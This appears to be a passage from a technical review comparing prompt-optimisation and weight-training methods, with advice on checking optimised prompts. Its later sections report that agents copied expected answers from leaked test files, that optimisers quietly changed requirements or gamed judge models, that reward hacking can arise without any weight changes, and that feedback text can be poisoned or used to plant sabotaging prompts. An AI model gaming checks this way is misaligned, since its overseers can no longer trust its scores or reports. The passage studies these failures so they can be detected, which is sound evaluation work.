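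Optimising a prompt on a small training set may make it worse. Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, gave several optimisers 30 hard school maths problems for training and tested GPT-4o mini on 50 others, running five searches for most methods. The starting prompt scored 62.4%, a request for step-by-step reasoning 68.0%, and a handwritten, structured maths prompt 70.0%. GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0%. Those from MAGE, which adds a memory of past runs and selects for brevity and safety, averaged 46.4%. OPRO returned the starting prompt every time.

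Singh attributes GEPA's drop to overfitting, but it looks more like a measurement error. In the search that Singh traces step by step, the starting prompt scored 33.3% on the training problems, and the paper elsewhere puts the model's starting accuracy at about 33%, not 62.4%. A gap that large between 30 training problems and 50 test problems is possible but would be unusual. If the optimised and fixed prompts were scored differently, GEPA may not have made anything worse. Singh also used a reimplementation of GEPA, which averaged 79.2% on a set of logic puzzles, exactly the starting prompt's score.

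The safer conclusion is that every comparison should include a hand-written prompt. Here it needed no optimisation and beat every optimiser that started from the plain instruction.

### Coding agents as optimisers

GEPA's optimiser model reads three trajectories at a time. Singh and colleagues, in their paper on coding agents, instead gave Claude Code a file with all the trajectories from 35 to 50 training tasks and asked it to write a page of advice for the next agent. Claude Code could write and run its own analysis code, but it ran no new rollouts.

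It typically computed statistics first and used them to choose which episodes to read. In a set of customer-service tasks, it found that the target model had looked up item details 284 times, and that 123 of those calls were exact duplicates. In a telecom task, a customer's phone had no service partly because of an unpaid bill, but the target model didn't call the payment tool in any of the 50 trajectories. Such an absence isn't obvious from a single trajectory, and neither GEPA nor SkillOpt wrote a rule about it.

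The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved by GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off. Every optimiser used only the same fixed pool of training tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the prompts.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Coding agent | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 56.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| Customer service, retail | 32.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
| Customer service, telecom | 19.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 25.8 |
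| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 | 38.7 |

The average gain was 16.6 points for the coding agent, 10.9 for GEPA and 5.3 for SkillOpt, which started from a slightly higher baseline on ALFWorld. Each test has only 40 or 50 tasks, run three times. The coding agent's lead over GEPA in retail is one extra success in 120 attempts, but its leads on ALFWorld and telecom are too large to dismiss.

GEPA was tested on a very small budget of 120 rollouts, enough for the starting prompt and two or three revisions when each full scoring takes 35 to 50. When Singh and colleagues also gave GEPA and SkillOpt separate validation tasks, one or the other beat the coding agent on all three benchmarks they reran. GEPA scored highest on retail (46.7%) and spreadsheets (56.7%), and SkillOpt on telecom (44.2%).

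A page of advice from the coding agent cost about $1.60, compared with $0.74 to $4.50 for GEPA and $13.90 to $74.70 for SkillOpt. The $1.60 excludes the cost of collecting the original trajectories, but a team already using an agent will have those in its logs. For such a team, the coding agent's advice looks like a good first thing to try.

### Training a model to write prompts

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained the weights of a prompt writer, starting from Qwen3.5-9B, to write prompts for a target model, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort. The prompt writer is given ten of the target model's answers, marked correct or incorrect, and writes one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is the target model's accuracy with that prompt on the same ten questions. Training covered 12,800 prompts per benchmark, which required at least 128,000 answers from the target model.

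On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, the trained writer's prompts averaged 51.6%, compared with 44.8% for prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol, 41.4% for those from Claude Opus 5 and 34.8% for the question alone. The trained writer also came first on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, with 27.5%, and it beat GEPA and TextGrad on both benchmarks. On PlanBench, which tests planning how to rearrange blocks, it scored 46.6%, behind GEPA (50.8%), TextGrad (51.5%) and Claude Opus 5 (58.1%).

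The trained prompt writer had already trained on thousands of questions from each of these benchmarks. On JustLogic, a benchmark it had never seen, its prompts scored 53.0% to 54.4%, depending on which benchmark it had trained on. GEPA, which could search on JustLogic itself, reached 65.5%, so searching on the new task worked better there than a general skill at writing prompts.

Part of the gain may come from making the model reason for longer, which a user could also do by raising the effort setting. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b improves a lot at higher reasoning effort, and then ran it on low effort. One of the trained writer's prompts contains instructions not to guess, to write out every step in full and to do a check at the end, which may work mostly by lengthening the reasoning.

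Training a prompt writer is also worthwhile only if it works better than running the same model for longer without training. Chen tested this by comparing StablePrompt, an older method that trains its prompt writer with reinforcement learning, with a copy whose weights stayed frozen. On classification tasks the two did equally well, but the frozen copy cost about a third as much. Training gained 1.8 points on exam questions and 4.4 points on tasks where the writer must infer an instruction from examples. The frozen copy closed the 4.4-point gap when it ran for 100 passes over the data instead of 30.

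### Demonstrations or instructions

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared optimisers that choose demonstrations with optimisers that rewrite instructions. According to Agrawal and colleagues, it found that choosing demonstrations often worked better and produced prompts that held up better on new questions. Rewritten instructions helped mainly when they contained something like worked examples. MIPRO's tests on Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

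Agrawal and colleagues report the opposite for newer models. Their optimiser, GEPA, writes only instructions, but it beat MIPROv2, which optimises both instructions and few-shot examples. Scores with GEPA's instructions also dropped less between validation and test. Agrawal and colleagues attribute these results to GEPA's design and to newer models being better at following instructions and reflecting on their outputs.

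GEPA and MIPROv2 differ in too many ways for their scores to show whether demonstrations help. Agrawal and colleagues also ran MIPROv2 without demonstrations, which is a cleaner comparison because the optimiser stays the same. On GPT-4.1 mini, it averaged 58.67 with demonstrations and 57.14 without them. The whole advantage came from HotpotQA, where it scored 58.00 with demonstrations and 38.00 without them. The original prompts also scored 38.00 on that task. On the other five tasks, the version without demonstrations scored 2.2 points higher on average, mostly because of PUPA (91.85 against 83.37).

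On HotpotQA, GEPA reached 69.00 with instructions alone, so instructions could also convey what the demonstrations taught, though MIPROv2's had not. The dispute may be partly about how well each optimiser writes instructions. When the model writing the instructions isn't shown why answers failed, demonstrations are a good way to supply what it missed. A model that is shown the failures can often state the rule directly, usually in fewer tokens. GEPA's prompts were about a third shorter than MIPROv2's.

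None of these experiments added optimised demonstrations to a GEPA prompt. The support desk could test this easily, since it already has labelled messages.

### Which edits go with better scores

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied which kinds of edit were associated with gains during prompt searches. They collected logs from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA on 11 benchmarks with five models. The main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2. GPT-4o rated each prompt from 1 to 10 on features such as clarity, irrelevant content and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning.

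For each feature, Gong and Wen compared the gain from edits that raised it with the gain from other edits. A raw comparison would mislead if, for example, optimisers tended to add "check your work" to weak prompts. Weak prompts have more room to improve, so the line would get credit for gains that any edit might have brought. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each edit was, given the earlier prompt's length, score and other properties, and gave more weight to unlikely edits.

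Testing twelve features in each of five task groups gave 60 comparisons. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance. Two remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings, both for tasks that require following a sequence of steps. On these tasks, edits that added irrelevant or redundant content were associated with gains 6.0 points lower, and edits that encouraged self-monitoring with gains 6.2 points higher. The self-monitoring result changed sign in one of three checks that each left out one dataset.

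The abstract also says that more complex prompts go with worse results in mathematics, but the results behind this claim were no longer significant after the correction. The models scored 97% on the maths benchmarks before optimisation, so a prompt edit could raise the score by at most 3 points but could lower it by far more.

Even the two surviving results are only associations, because optimisers often change several things in one edit and choose edits in response to failures that the weighting can't fully account for. An experiment would add a self-monitoring line to a random half of the prompts. The study is useful for choosing which lines to test that way.

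### What a fair comparison must report

A comparison should report how many calls failed or hit the output limit, as well as the scores of a short prompt and a careful hand-written one. In Giummarra and colleagues' first Qwen run, 40 of the 250 baseline maths calls failed, so a prompt that only avoided timeouts would have seemed to improve the model's maths.

Comparing an optimiser with a generate-and-select control that uses the same number of rollouts shows what the optimiser's more elaborate parts add. Every method should have the same optimiser model, training data and feedback. The task description should specify what the model receives as input, since "HotpotQA" can mean two different tasks. The compute reported for each method should include the rollouts, the optimiser model's tokens, any training of a prompt-writing model, and the length of the final prompt multiplied by its expected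 number of uses.

One search per method is rarely enough to compare two optimisers. In Singh's maths experiment, GEPA's score had a standard deviation of 7 points between searches. For two methods that vary this much, the difference in score has a standard error of about 10 points with one search each, and 4.4 points with five each. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 5 points requires about 31 searches per method. Someone able to run that many would learn more from one search per method on each of 31 tasks, because people usually need to choose an optimiser for a task that nobody has tested.

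The support desk has too few test messages to show which of two good optimisers is better. It can start with generate-and-select, and try GEPA only if the remaining errors seem to share a cause that a written rule could fix.

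## Choosing between a better prompt and new weights

Suppose the support desk runs an open model on its own servers, and the model still makes too many errors with the best prompt the desk has found. The desk could train the model's weights instead. A common training method for tasks with a metric is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), and several studies have compared it or similar methods with prompt search.

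### How GRPO changes the weights

DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, as *CALM* (2025), a paper on automatic algorithm design, notes. The model answers each task several times, and each answer gets the relative score $A_i$ introduced earlier, which is positive if the answer beat the group's average and negative if it fell short. A gradient step then changes the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_i A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid p, x),$$

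where $\alpha$ is the step size. The step makes above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable. The full method also limits how far one round can shift the probability of any token, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the desk's model labels Alex Turner's message four times and answers low, medium, medium and low. The correct label is low, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the values of $A_i$ are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO applies the same $A_i$ to every token in an answer, including any reasoning that didn't affect whether the label was correct. It needs many groups to average out the resulting noise.

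*ReAPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of GRPO, points out that if all the answers in a group score the same, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With 12 answers per group and a 1% chance of success on each, only 11% of groups contain a success, and at a 0.1% chance only 1.2% do. GRPO therefore works best on behaviour that the model already shows some of the time.

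### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA and GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task, and the table's last column gives GEPA's budget. The scores are percentages on the test set.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
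| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks and led by about 6 points on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia. On the other four, GEPA's average lead is 0.7 points. Its lead on LiveBench-Math is less than one question out of about 122, and GRPO's lead on AIME is nine answers out of 150, so either could be due to chance.

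The maths scores are also hard to trust because, in Chen's rerun, Qwen3 8B scored higher on both maths benchmarks with its original prompts than it did here after GRPO or GEPA.

GEPA's leads on the search tasks are too large to be chance, at 57 extra questions out of 300 on HotpotQA and 41 extra claims out of 300 on HoVer. GEPA had better information on these tasks, because its textual feedback listed the documents still missing after each search, whereas GRPO received one number for the whole run. A sentence added to the prompt can tell the model not to repeat the question as its second query, while GRPO can only make better queries gradually more likely once the model happens to write one. This advantage of working with text depends on someone having labelled the right documents. GEPA's lead would probably shrink if the metric returned only right or wrong.

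Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure compares the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best prompt on IFBench with GRPO's full 24,000. Over their full budgets, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer. These counts leave out the calls in which the model rewrote prompts, but each search on Qwen3 8B made only 17 to 90 of those, so including them would change little.

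A more serious objection is that GRPO may not have had enough training. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their runs had 500 steps of 48 rollouts each, and they describe accumulating gradients over 20 steps before each update. If those are the same steps, the weights changed only 25 times.

The GRPO runs also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the correction in these runs was the product of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, 0.8% as many as the original. To check whether LoRA had held GRPO back, the GEPA paper also trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer with two searches, and GEPA's lead was about the same. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on this task, but the check doesn't show what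 a longer GRPO run would have achieved.

### Where prompt search gained little

Gao and colleagues used GEPA to optimise a prompt for Qwen3-4B on 30 problems from AIME 2024, but the prompt did not improve the model's scores on later competitions. With it, the model scored 46.87% on AIME 2025 and 54.22% on AIME 2026, compared with 47.03% and 54.38% for the base model. On IFBench, where a good prompt for one question tends to suit the others, GEPA raised the score from 35.03% to 39.12%.

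GEPA's maths prompt also contained details memorised from the training set. One rule was useful only for problems about line segments of fixed length that run from the x-axis to the y-axis.

The p1 method trains a second copy of Qwen3-4B to write prompts. It uses a variant of GRPO in which each output is a whole prompt, scored by the frozen model's accuracy with that prompt. Training on two problems produced a prompt that instructs the model to think aloud, including its doubts and dead ends. With this prompt, the model scored 54.01% on AIME 2025 and 62.24% on AIME 2026. Other choices of one to four problems gave between 44.95% and 50.10% on AIME 2025, so the method depends heavily on which problems it trains on. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best choice of problems gained only 1.4 points.

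Gao and colleagues show that a better prompt can exist even when GEPA fails to find one. They never trained the model that solves the problems, so their results don't show that new weights would have done better.

Simpler ways of improving a prompt may also do better than GEPA. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) repeatedly revise a single prompt, using a teacher model that reads feedback from the rollouts. The method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools for testing prompts and reflecting on errors. The agent matched or exceeded GEPA on six public benchmarks with 2 to 7 times fewer rollouts. In the comparison with GRPO, Qwen3 8B rewrote its own prompts, so a stronger optimiser model might have widened GEPA's lead.

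### Training on preferences

Zhou and Cheng compared prompt search with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the weights on pairs of answers to the same question. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, while keeping the model close to its starting point. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
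|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 19.41 | 41.38 |
| DPO | 21.01 | 39.99 |
| MIPROv2 | 22.57 | 40.86 |
| GEPA | 21.29 | 43.02 |
| Zhou and Cheng's search, random selection | 21.96 | 45.15 |

DPO beat the plain prompt in only three of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. Its one large gain was on HotpotQA with Llama, from 32.33 to 41.00, but MIPROv2 scored higher there, at 44.89.

This was a weak test of preference training. DPO trained on at most 600 answers, four for each of up to 150 questions, while Zhou and Cheng's search used up to 6,000 answers for validation alone. They acknowledge that the two methods didn't use equal resources. DPO also can't learn from a question if its four answers are equally good. Llama got about 9% of answers right on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and at that rate at least two thirds of the questions would have no correct answer among the four. The results show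 that a small amount of DPO isn't a substitute for a prompt search, but they are weak evidence about training with more data.

### Changing the prompt and the weights together

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, change both at once. In each round, the model answers ten problems, five times under each of three prompts. These 150 rollouts serve three purposes:

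1. The training step compares each answer with the average for the same problem and prompt, and updates the weights, much as in GRPO.
2. The program ranks the three prompts by their scores and updates a rating for each, using TrueSkill, a system for rating game players. Ranks are safer than raw scores because the weights change from round to round.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads successful and failed answers under the best prompt, and proposes at most two edits per problem. The edited prompt joins the pool for later rounds.

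The frozen copy sometimes also combines rules from several prompts. The prompt search needs no rollouts of its own. The table compares this method with reinforcement learning (RL) under a fixed prompt. The maths model was DeepSeek-V3.1, and the search model was gpt-oss-120b.

| Test | RL only | RL with evolving prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| HMMT, November 2025 (maths) | 50.0 | 52.7 |
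| BeyondAIME (harder maths) | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Questions that require searching | 44.2 | 48.6 |

Most of these results come from single runs on small tests. The gain is about one problem out of 30 on AIME and about three questions out of 64 on search. The BeyondAIME result has the best support because it held across three random seeds, and a GRPO run with the same amount of compute scored only about 39%.

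Zhang and colleagues suggest that prompts store knowledge that people can put into words, while weights store skills that come with practice. One rule in their maths prompts recommends a technique for sums over pairs of numbers with no common factor. Some rules left out necessary conditions, but people could read the rules and correct them, which they can't do with a change in the weights.

On the search questions, RL alone scored 44.2% and evolving prompts alone scored 34.0%, the reverse of what Agrawal and colleagues found on HotpotQA. The set-ups differed in several ways. GEPA improved a system with two fixed searches and was told which documents were missing, whereas the agent here chose its own searches and the prompt editor was given only the correct answer. The ten-point gap is also only six or seven questions out of 64. Neither method has a general advantage on search tasks.

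A simpler combination is to improve the prompt first and then train with it. Suppose a better prompt raises the chance of success on a hard task from 1% to 10%. The share of 12-answer groups with at least one success then rises from 11% to 72%, so GRPO learns from far more of its rollouts.

### What should decide

The choice depends first on access to the weights. Some companies offer fine-tuning of their private models, but often not of the strongest ones. Switching to a weaker open model to train it can lower performance by more than the training raises it. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.03 with its original prompts, more than Qwen3 8B scored after GRPO. With prompts written by GEPA, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 65.22. Unlike trained weights, prompts can also be reused with another model. The ones GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini to 62.03, although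 other studies have found gains that didn't carry over.

The number of examples matters too. GEPA's search used 45 training and 45 validation problems on AIME, and 150 and 300 on HotpotQA. GRPO used the same training sets and went through each HotpotQA question about 13 times. Either method can overfit so few examples, but a person can read a prompt and delete a rule that applies to only one problem. Training the weights makes more sense with thousands of varied examples, or with a simulator that generates new tasks. These studies don't show how many examples it takes for training to become the better choice.

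The choice should also depend on what the model lacks. A missing fact belongs in the prompt or in retrieved documents, because GRPO could reinforce it only after the model guessed it. Changing the weights is better when the model shows an ability only some of the time and no instruction makes it reliable. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, 99% of groups of 12 attempts contain both successes and failures, so GRPO can learn from nearly every group.

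It is still sensible to look for a better prompt before training, because finding one may make training unnecessary. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) describes such a search for a model that asks questions for an agent. The first search appeared to improve the score by 87%, but on 24 fresh tasks the gain was 0.027, which could easily be chance. The winning prompt was longer than the original, and padding the original to the same length with meaningless text worked just as well. A second, stricter search found no better prompt. The paper concludes that the room for improvement lay in what the model could learn through training.

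Neither choice protects against a faulty metric, since prompt search and GRPO can both lead to reward hacking.

### What a long prompt costs to run

A trained model may need only a short prompt, whereas an optimised prompt adds tokens to every call. With $N$ calls, $L$ extra tokens per call and a price of $c$ dollars per million input tokens, the extra cost is

$$\frac{N \times L \times c}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

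Adding 2,000 tokens to a prompt that is sent a million times adds two billion tokens, which cost $1,000 at the $0.50 per million assumed for the support desk. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for repeated text, they cost $100. With a model that costs ten times as much, the figures are $10,000 and $1,000.

The discount depends on how often calls arrive, because providers store the repeated text for a limited time. A million calls a month is one every 2.6 seconds, which is frequent enough to get the discount. A desk that gets ten messages a day would probably pay full price for most of them, though at that volume the cost is trivial.

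The one-off cost of the search is small by comparison. GEPA's searches with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 for six tasks, or about $14 each. GRPO needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory for training and others to produce the rollouts, and someone then has to host the trained model. At an assumed $2 an hour, running one GPU all month costs $1,440, which is more than the 2,000 extra tokens cost at $0.50 per million, even without the discount. Training can save money when the prompted model is expensive and the discount doesn't apply, if a cheaper model does as well after training.

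A team that already hosts its own model can sometimes train the effect of a long prompt into the weights. It runs the model with the prompt, collects the answers, and fine-tunes the model to give the same answers without the prompt. This is called context distillation, and it is worthwhile when the prompt is long, rarely changes and is sent with every call. For the support desk's 100,000 messages, the extra 2,000 tokens would cost $100, or $10 with the discount, which is too little to justify training a model just to shorten the prompt.

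## Checking an optimised prompt before and after it is put to use

Suppose the support desk's search has found a prompt that beats the old one on the 68 test messages. That result covers only what the metric measures on the model the desk uses now. Before switching, the desk can read the new prompt, look into the feedback that shaped it, run it on many more messages and have people judge some of the answers. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, since the desk can reject a prompt that fails them without running the rest.

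### Reading the new prompt

Comparing the optimised prompt line by line with the old one shows what the search added, changed and deleted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt searches in production, mostly for reviewing legal and commercial documents. There, a program checks every proposed edit before a model reviews it. The program limits the number of added examples, looks for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still asks for the same output format. These checks use almost no compute. In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing failures and writing and reviewing the edit took about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases took about 45 million.

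Text copied from a training example is a warning sign, because it may help only with that example. Wahi's reviewing model rejects edits that repeat about ten consecutive words from a training case. But a prompt can fit its examples too closely without copying them. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 16 of 19 prompts from one optimiser shared no eight-word sequence with the benchmark's examples. The average gain of the 17 prompts that the optimiser had edited still shrank from 7.9 points on the validation questions, which it had seen, to 5.2 on the test questions.

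Some specific rules are legitimate. Wahi's test is whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the evaluation set. "A deadline within 48 hours is urgent" passes if that is the company's policy, but not if the optimiser inferred the 48 hours from three messages that happened to fit. The wording is the same in both cases, so the person reading the prompt must know the policy.

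The comparison may also show that a requirement has changed. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, call this prompt hacking. They had optimisers rewrite 148 prompts, each with instructions that a program can check, so that GPT-4o would follow them more reliably. In one case, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". In another, it banned words that the original prompt had allowed. Such prompts pass the check more often, but the user gets something other than what they asked for.

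A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for this, and 37% of those from PrefPO, the researchers' own method. PrefPO has a model compare the outputs of two prompts against written criteria, then revises the prompt that lost. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the rates are rough. TextGrad did slightly better on the benchmark itself, where 84.5% of its prompts passed all 20 trial runs, compared with 82.4% of PrefPO's.

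Singhal and colleagues also measured what they call prompt hygiene, which covers length, repetition and ease of reading and maintenance. On average, TextGrad's prompts were 14.7 times as long as the originals and PrefPO's 4.7 times. The judge model rated the prompts on readability, clarity of specification and maintainability, giving TextGrad's 2.76 out of 6, PrefPO's 5.16 and the originals 5.50. People also preferred PrefPO's prompts to TextGrad's, by 3.53 to 2.60 on a sample of ten, but they agreed very little with one another. Length is the most trustworthy of these measures, and it matters for checking because few people will carefully read several pages after every search.

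Reading a prompt can't show what it will do. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's goal, so that it searched for a prompt that made GPT-5 mini fail while still stating the task correctly. The resulting prompt combined ordinary instructions with a few facts that a reader would probably have found odd but harmless, such as that honey never spoils. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number.

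Similarly, in Wahi's work, the reviewing model approved six edits that lowered the pass rate when the system ran them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system restored the previous version each time. The support desk can do the same if it keeps every version and records which one produced each answer.

### Tracing a rule back to its feedback

If optimisation has removed a useful rule from the prompt, the feedback may be wrong. In one of Wahi's cases, the software that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked some faulty contracts as compliant. When an agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, the metric counted this as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score. Melcer and colleagues had found that wrong labels did little harm, but their prompts gained mostly general advice, whereas the tax rules were specific.

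Anyone who can alter the labels, the scoring script or the text that the optimiser model reads can also deliberately influence the prompt. At a support desk, customers write some of that text, so a misleading message could lead the optimiser model to add a bad rule to the shared prompt. The desk can limit who edits labels, record where each training example came from, and tell the optimiser model to treat messages as data. These measures are not a complete defence, so the final test set should come from a source that the search cannot read or change.

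The answers can also leak. In Wahi's early runs, agents could open files that held earlier test results, and they copied the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts, but 68.1% once they had no access to files. The perfect score was suspicious because one expected answer wrongly treated a full stop as a serious violation, which no sensible analysis would have done.

Wahi now plants impossible cases, called canaries, in the evaluation sets. The support desk could do this by giving a few messages an invented label, such as "violet", that does not appear in its instructions. If the system returns "violet", it has probably seen the answers. The canaries should stay out of the training set, where an optimiser could learn the label, and out of the reported score.

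### Requirements that the metric doesn't score

A prompt usually contains requirements that the metric doesn't measure, such as an output format or a length limit. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) fixed their hypotheses and tests before running GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on three benchmarks. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to output only a JSON object, cite passages from the input, answer "UNANSWERABLE" when the passages weren't enough, and keep the answer within 20 words. Only correct answers counted towards the optimisers' scores, and a program checked the other requirements afterwards.

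For each requirement, Han and Kim counted the questions where only the new prompt's answer broke it, then subtracted those where only the old prompt's answer did. On this measure, citation validity fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points with the optimised prompts, while the share of correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points.

The cause was the 200-token output limit. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and many outputs hit the limit before the object appeared. The researchers had decided in advance to count an output without a readable object as breaking every requirement about its content. Such outputs accounted for 98.4% of the new citation failures. Han and Kim then ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

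| HotpotQA result | Output limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| No readable answer (%) | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net rise in citation failures (points) | 200 | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

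With the higher limit, the citation problem disappeared and MIPROv2 went from the worst of the three optimisers to the best. The model still broke the instruction to output only JSON by writing reasoning first in 26% to 62% of outputs. It had also broken this instruction under the starting prompt, but usually by putting formatting marks around the JSON, which software can easily remove. A strict program would reject both kinds of output, while a tolerant one would skip the reasoning.

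Reading the prompts wouldn't have revealed the problem. The key phrase of each requirement was still there in 61 of 63 cases.

Adding the requirements to the metric, so that any violation reduced an answer's score to zero, made GEPA's and TextGrad's prompts produce valid JSON more often but lowered their accuracy by 6 and 14 points respectively. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt. Raising the limit was the better fix here.

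These results come from one target model and short searches of at most 500 calls, and the large effects appeared only on HotpotQA. Han and Kim hadn't planned the analysis that led to the output-limit explanation, though the rerun with the higher limit makes it convincing.

The support desk should run both prompts on the same messages, with the output limit and software it will use in production. If several requirements fail on the same outputs, and those outputs are exactly as long as the limit, the cause is probably truncation. If one requirement fails on complete outputs, the new wording is more likely to be the cause.

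Checks of format and length don't need labels, so the desk can run them on thousands of old messages. If there are no violations in the 68 test messages, the true rate could still be as high as 4.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With no violations in 2,000 messages, the upper end is 0.15%.

### When the score rises but the work doesn't improve

In another of Wahi's cases, a judge model scored an agent's explanations of contract faults by comparing them with those of human reviewers. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of these terms, and the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding faults. Signs of this kind of reward hacking are a jump in one score while related scores stay flat, and the same phrases recurring across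 answers.

Wahi compares three ways to exploit a faulty metric in the framework paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A trainer can change the weights, a system can sample many answers and return the one with the highest score, or an optimiser can rewrite the prompt. Let $J$ be the expected score, as before, and $T$ the true quality of the work. The clearest sign of hacking is a step from policy $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$ where

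$$J(\pi_{t+1}) > J(\pi_t) \quad \text{and} \quad T(\pi_{t+1}) < T(\pi_t).$$

In the contract case $J$ rose and precision stayed the same, which is a milder version.

Picking the best of $n$ answers shifts the distribution of answers from the original by a KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 answers. Limiting a prompt's length gives no useful bound like this.

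A method that is limited in how far it can shift a model's answers isn't necessarily safer. Wahi invented an example with five possible answers, where average true quality started at 0.31 and the stand-in for prompting could shift probability between answers only in a restricted way. When the metric overrated two rare, poor answers, this restricted method still raised true quality to 0.60, while picking the best of thousands of samples lowered it to about 0.10. When the metric instead overrated a poor answer that the model already gave half the time, the restricted method lowered true quality to 0.04 while raising the score to 0.87. The example involves no language model, but it suggests looking first for faults in the metric that reward what the model already tends to do, such as writing long explanations.

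Experiments confirm that reward hacking can happen without any change to a model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited college application essays over five rounds, while another copy of GPT-3.5 acted as judge, giving scores and advice. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, and the human scores fell in the last round.

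Pan and colleagues found a clear gap between the judge's scores and human scores when the writer and the judge were shown the same number of earlier rounds. The gap was statistically insignificant when they were shown different numbers, and a judge model that was shown only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. The study looked at revisions within a conversation, not a reusable prompt, but its results are a good reason to have the final scoring done by a judge that took no part in the search.

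Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared reinforcement learning with methods that don't change the weights. They built 72 simulated rule systems, covering areas such as airline fares and drug patents, and rewarded a model for getting good outcomes under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of rollouts.

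| Method | Real rules, with later fixes removed | Invented rules | The invented rules, moved to fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Many independent samples | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

Reinforcement learning scored highest on the real rules, but EvoPrompt did slightly better on the invented ones and clearly better on the fictional versions. Liu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting, but only on a single simulated social media platform.

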